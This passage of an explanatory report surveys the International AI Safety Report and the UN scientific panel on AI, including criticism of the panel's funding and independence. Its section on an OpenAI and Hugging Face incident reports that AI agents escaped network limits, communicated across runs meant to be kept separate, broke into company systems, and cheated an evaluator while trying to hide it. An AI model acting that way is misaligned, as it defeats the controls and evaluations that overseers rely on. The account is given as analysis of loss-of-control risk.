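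At the Delhi summit, the lawyer Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the report, asked a panel what had changed between the two editions. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio pointed to the rise of AI agents that work for long periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight. These changes in the technology help to explain why the writers wanted to focus on the frontier.

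### The UN panel takes up the broader subjects

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The UN General Assembly had set up the panel and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. Several other members had worked on the International AI Safety Report, including Hoda Heidari, one of the writers of the 2025 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran, who represented India on that edition's advisory panel.

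The result looks like the division of labour that Carnegie and Oxford Martin researchers proposed in 2024, with a broad UN assessment beside a narrower scientific one. Unlike in their proposal, the same person leads both. The UN panel also reports every year, faster than they expected, and its findings do not need the UN's approval.

The panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains: AI science; applications in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability. It includes AI's benefits, which the International AI Safety Report mostly leaves out. One example is AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The panel also adopted the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting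 early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

The UN panel's report gives more prominence to some of the subjects that the 2026 edition had dropped. Several of its main findings concern the AI divide and the concentration of the industry, and it cites recent estimates that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The environment gets less attention, sharing a chapter of about three pages with security. Human rights has a chapter, and the panel says that many harms fall mainly on people who are already disadvantaged, but no chapter title mentions bias, privacy or copyright. So far, the UN's coverage is as broad as the 2025 edition's but less detailed, though the panel did not set out to cover every risk and its next report may go further.

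Critics have questioned the panel's approach and independence. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio objected to a definition of AI that describes systems as learning "from experience" and leaves out the people who build them. His complaint shows that a long list of harms may not satisfy critics focused on present harms if it obscures who is responsible for them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* noted that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticisms about funding raise serious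 questions about trust, but they do not show that funders influenced which risks the panel covered.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief, in September 2026, to loss of control rather than to one of the subjects that the International AI Safety Report had dropped. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines how AI agents behaved in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. The agents bypassed limits on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

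In January 2025, Bengio and his co-authors treated loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), he named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

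People stopped the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control as the 2025 report defines it, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The incident comes much closer to meeting the UN panel's broader definition, which requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it warned that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

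The panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. Both could be true, since weak security can explain how the agents got out but not why they tried. A sceptic could fairly reply that the break-ins reveal little about agents with other jobs, because agents in hacking exercises are bound to look for holes. That reply is less convincing for the attempt to deceive the evaluator, which was not part of any hacking exercise.

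80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, went further in *'Warning shots' for AI*. It argued that events were confirming arguments that had once been theoretical, and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. This is a general view from the severe-risk camp, and neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report has endorsed it.

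### Plans for further reports

No third edition of the International AI Safety Report had appeared by early December 2026. The first two came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between, so a third would not yet be late. The report's long-term host is uncertain. In January 2025, the UK's science and technology department promised to provide the secretariat until there was a suitable international host (DSIT, 2025). British officials still provided it for the second edition, together with Bengio's institute in Montreal. At the Delhi summit, Bengio pledged to keep supporting such assessments. The UN panel's next annual report should be ready for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.
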